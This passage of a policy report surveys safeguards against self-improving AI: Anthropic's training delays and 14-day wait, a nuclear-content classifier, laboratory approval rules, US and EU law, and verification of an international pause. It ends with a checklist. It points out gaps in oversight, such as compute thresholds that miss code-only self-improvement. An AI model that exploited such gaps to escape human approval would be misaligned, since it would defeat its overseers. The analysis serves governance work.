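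Anthropic has slowed down at two points. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

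Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly understates this effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of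 nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The wait has more effect because it applies to every new model. A rough formula for the total is

delay = n × w × (1 − 1/g)

where n is the number of model generations before some milestone, w is the wait, and g is how many times faster research goes with each new model than with the one before. Research doesn't stop during the wait, since people and older models carry on, so each wait costs only part of its length. To take invented numbers, let n be six and g be 1.5. A 14-day wait then delays the milestone by 28 days, and a 60-day wait by 120.

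These figures are close to a more careful estimate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. With the invented numbers above, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for every model.

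Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to keep new models out of its own research for two weeks so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Lifland thinks the wait is useful practice. That seems right, because a company that has never managed a two-week wait is unlikely to manage six months. So far, though, the wait is only a promise, and people have forecast its effect but nobody has measured it.

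Anthropic also restricts its customers. Willison (2026) quotes its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that make Claude less effective at frontier model development, such as building training systems or designing AI chips. These measures are among the few safeguards that could slow a small self-improvement company, provided the company relies on Claude. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objects that a company that wants everyone to slow down should also stop its own staff from using its best model. The 14-day wait does this only temporarily.

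### Nuclear knowledge

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear content that it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a program that screens conversations with Claude. Dividing the work this way meant that the NNSA did not have to share secrets and Anthropic did not have to share its users' conversations.

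In a test on a few hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. It later flagged some harmless real conversations, many about events in the Middle East, and Anthropic used a second check to clear them.

Energy research is a harder setting for the classifier. If 150 of the test prompts were harmless, then by the rule used for the coated fuel particles, the classifier might still wrongly flag up to 2% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a fusion laboratory whose agents sent 10,000 nuclear queries a day could get 200 false alarms daily, and its staff might stop reading them. The real rate may be far lower, but no published test covers agents doing long research projects on reactor materials.

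A developer could also keep sensitive material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtered text related to biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The model still lacked most of this knowledge after considerable further training, and it performed no worse on unrelated tasks. This is encouraging for a battery model, which needs no nuclear knowledge. Filtering would suit a reactor model less well, because peaceful and military nuclear physics overlap so much.

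American law restricts some of this knowledge whatever its source. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" includes information on weapon design and on producing fissile material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified without any official decision. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission applied the law to KMS Fusion, a private company working on laser fusion with its own money. An AI system could presumably produce restricted data too, and a company without security clearance might not recognise it.

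Other rules control who may receive technology. American companies need authorisation from the Department of Energy to share unpublished reactor technology with many foreign countries and their citizens, including those employed in the United States. Published research is mostly exempt. An AI agent that sends its results to partners abroad could break these rules in seconds, so the company would need to check results before they leave the system.

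Export controls on AI chips are meant instead to slow other countries' AI development. Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks safety agreements with China. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months despite the controls. Amodei himself says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

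### Approving experiments and purchases

The strongest existing rule on hazardous experiments is a general workplace safety rule that doesn't specifically address AI. Since 1990, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to keep a written safety plan stating which procedures need the employer's approval in advance. The rule applies to private start-ups as well as universities.

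A supervisor can review each experiment when people choose only a few at a time. If software chose 300 recipes a day and the supervisor spent five minutes on each, a day's reviews would take 25 hours. A laboratory therefore has to approve a range of ingredients, temperatures and quantities, and let the software choose within it. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* worked within similar limits. This is sensible for small changes to a known electrolyte, but two permitted ingredients can still react dangerously together. The laboratory could have a chemist approve new combinations, even those within the limits.

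Physical interlocks work whether or not anyone has read the recipe. A furnace can cut its own power above a set temperature, and international standards for industrial robots call for guards or sensors that stop a robot when a person enters its space. Factories have long used these devices. They work regardless of the AI's goals, much as the control software on the DIII-D tokamak can reject a learned controller's request for too much heating power. But an interlock covers only the hazard its designer thought of, and sometimes a sudden stop is dangerous too.

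Some limits on purchasing chemicals exist. ChemCrow, the chemistry agent described in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), has a tool that checks a requested compound against lists of controlled chemicals and stops the work if it finds a match. Sellers in the European Union have 24 hours to report suspicious orders for chemicals that could be used in explosives. The United States had a security programme for sites that held dangerous chemicals, but Congress let it lapse in July 2023.

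Purchasing limits will matter more if agents handle money. Tomašev and colleagues envisage an economy in which AI agents and human researchers negotiate and trade for scarce laboratory resources. An agent that was not allowed to order a substance might pay another laboratory to do the experiment. That laboratory would have to check the request as carefully as the agent's own laboratory would, and no common standard requires this.

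### What American and European law covers

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive feature | Main gap for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
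| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | A federal regulator that can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before an advanced model's release | A company may never release a system it uses in-house |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures take 18 months to start |

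The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a self-improvement programme would need, because evaluators inside a company could see a system that the public never uses. But if Congress passed it in early 2027, most of it would take effect in the second half of 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research entirely in 2027.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive asks for risk assessments, mandatory outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve its successors. Amodei would let the government block internal training as well as releases. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that companies that comply with a new law should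 still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already imposes some duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

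The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce severe risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. But the Act exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company that used its system only to look for new electrolytes might argue that it is exempt.

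### Why compute thresholds miss capable models

Lawmakers chose training compute as a threshold because a company can estimate it before a model exists, but it has become a poor guide to ability. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so California's duties for individual models may not apply to some of the most capable systems in the world. Europe's lower threshold probably covers more of them.

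A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful every year. The critique of OpenAI's threshold cites an Epoch AI estimate that pretraining efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. A tenfold gain takes about 3.3 doublings, so a model that needs 10^26 operations today could need 10^25 in 15 months at the fastest estimated rate, or in four years at the slowest. Lawmakers could keep lowering the compute threshold, but it would then cover more and more ordinary models.

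An AI system may improve itself without any training. Weco AI's AIDE² rewrote the code around a language model without changing the model itself, which adds nothing to the model's total training compute. Such improvements, however large, would go undetected under a law based on that total.

Regulators could set rules for companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested a threshold based on a company's annual spending on AI research, with $1 billion as an example. This would cover Anthropic whatever the size of its training runs, but it could miss Recursive, which has raised $650 million in total.

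The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap would affect self-improvement by any route, because even a system that only rewrites code has to run experiments. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, halving the computing power for experiments would slow progress by 27%. If AI had multiplied research labour by ten, a regulator would have to cut that computing power to about a seventeenth to return progress to its old pace. Enforcing the cap would also require distinguishing a company's research from the work its processors do for customers.

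### Human approval and a pause that others can verify

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Their proposed international rule would cover a system that built a successor of similar or greater ability.

The rule does not define approval. Socher's planned system would test many changes at once, and a manager who approved a month of its work in advance would comply without understanding any of the changes. A stricter rule would require a person to understand what had changed before the next generation began. This might slow the loop more than any of the waits, because people would have to read and test each change.

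In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not reached a binding agreement on self-improvement, though the United States and China have set up a hotline for AI incidents. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI lists the goal of finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. In a separate policy statement, the company promises to promote international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development.

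*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools still needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they want governments involved because each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that nobody has worked out what "pacing" would mean in practice, and that policymakers in a hurry may choose a flawed version.

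Verification would begin with finding the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor smaller runs and clusters of more than about 16 high-end AI chips, and restrict dangerous AI research. These limits are low enough to cover a company such as Recursive, but inspectors would also have to track a great many computers that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

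Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six approaches that could back one another up. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to cheat. The study considers sites with thousands of chips, so it is less useful for monitoring a small company that improves its system by rewriting code.

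Lifland thinks a long slowdown would be impossible without such an agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than the many years he believes alignment research needs. Amodei puts more weight on domestic law and considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about how long alignment will take, the 60-to-90-day wait is far too short, and verification should get much more money than it does.

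### Checklist

In the table, "in use" means at least one organisation applies the safeguard now, and "missing" means nobody has a working version. The "small company" is one that develops self-improving AI, has little revenue and has not trained a very large model.

The laboratory rules cover small organisations better than the AI rules do. Safety law treats a chemical as equally hazardous in a start-up and a large company, whereas most AI rules depend on a company's own policy, its revenue or the size of its models.

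| Safeguard | Status | Reaches a small self-improvement company? | Reaches a private self-driving laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for AI research | In use at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Only if it adopts its own | No |
| Independent measurement of those thresholds | Proposed | Not at present | No |
| Embedded evaluators | In use at Anthropic; proposed in US law | Not at present | No |
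| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | Promised by Anthropic, as an experiment | No | No |
| 60-to-90-day wait required by law | Proposed | Only if the law counts its system as a frontier model | No |
| Limits on AI help with building frontier models | In use at Anthropic | Yes, if it relies on Claude | Rarely relevant |
| Safety case before training continues | Promised by OpenAI, as a long-term aim | No | No |
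| Nuclear-content classifier | In use at Anthropic | Only through Claude | Only through Claude |
| Restricted-data and nuclear export rules | In use | Yes, in the United States | Yes, in the United States |
| Advance approval of hazardous procedures | In use under US workplace law | Only if it runs a laboratory | Yes |
| Physical interlocks | In use | Only if it runs a laboratory | Yes, though designs vary |
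| Checks on chemical orders | In use in places | Rarely relevant | Partly |
| Common safety standard for experiments chosen by AI | Missing | Only if it runs a laboratory | It would |
| State and EU duties for advanced models | In use | Mostly not | No |
| Federal power to block dangerous models | Proposed | Depends on the final definitions | Probably not |
| Cap on computing power for AI research | Proposed | Depends on where the cap is set | No |
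| Human approval of each self-improvement step | Proposed | It would, if countries made it law | Only if its AI redesigns itself |
| Internationally verified pause | Missing | Only with very low limits on chips | No |
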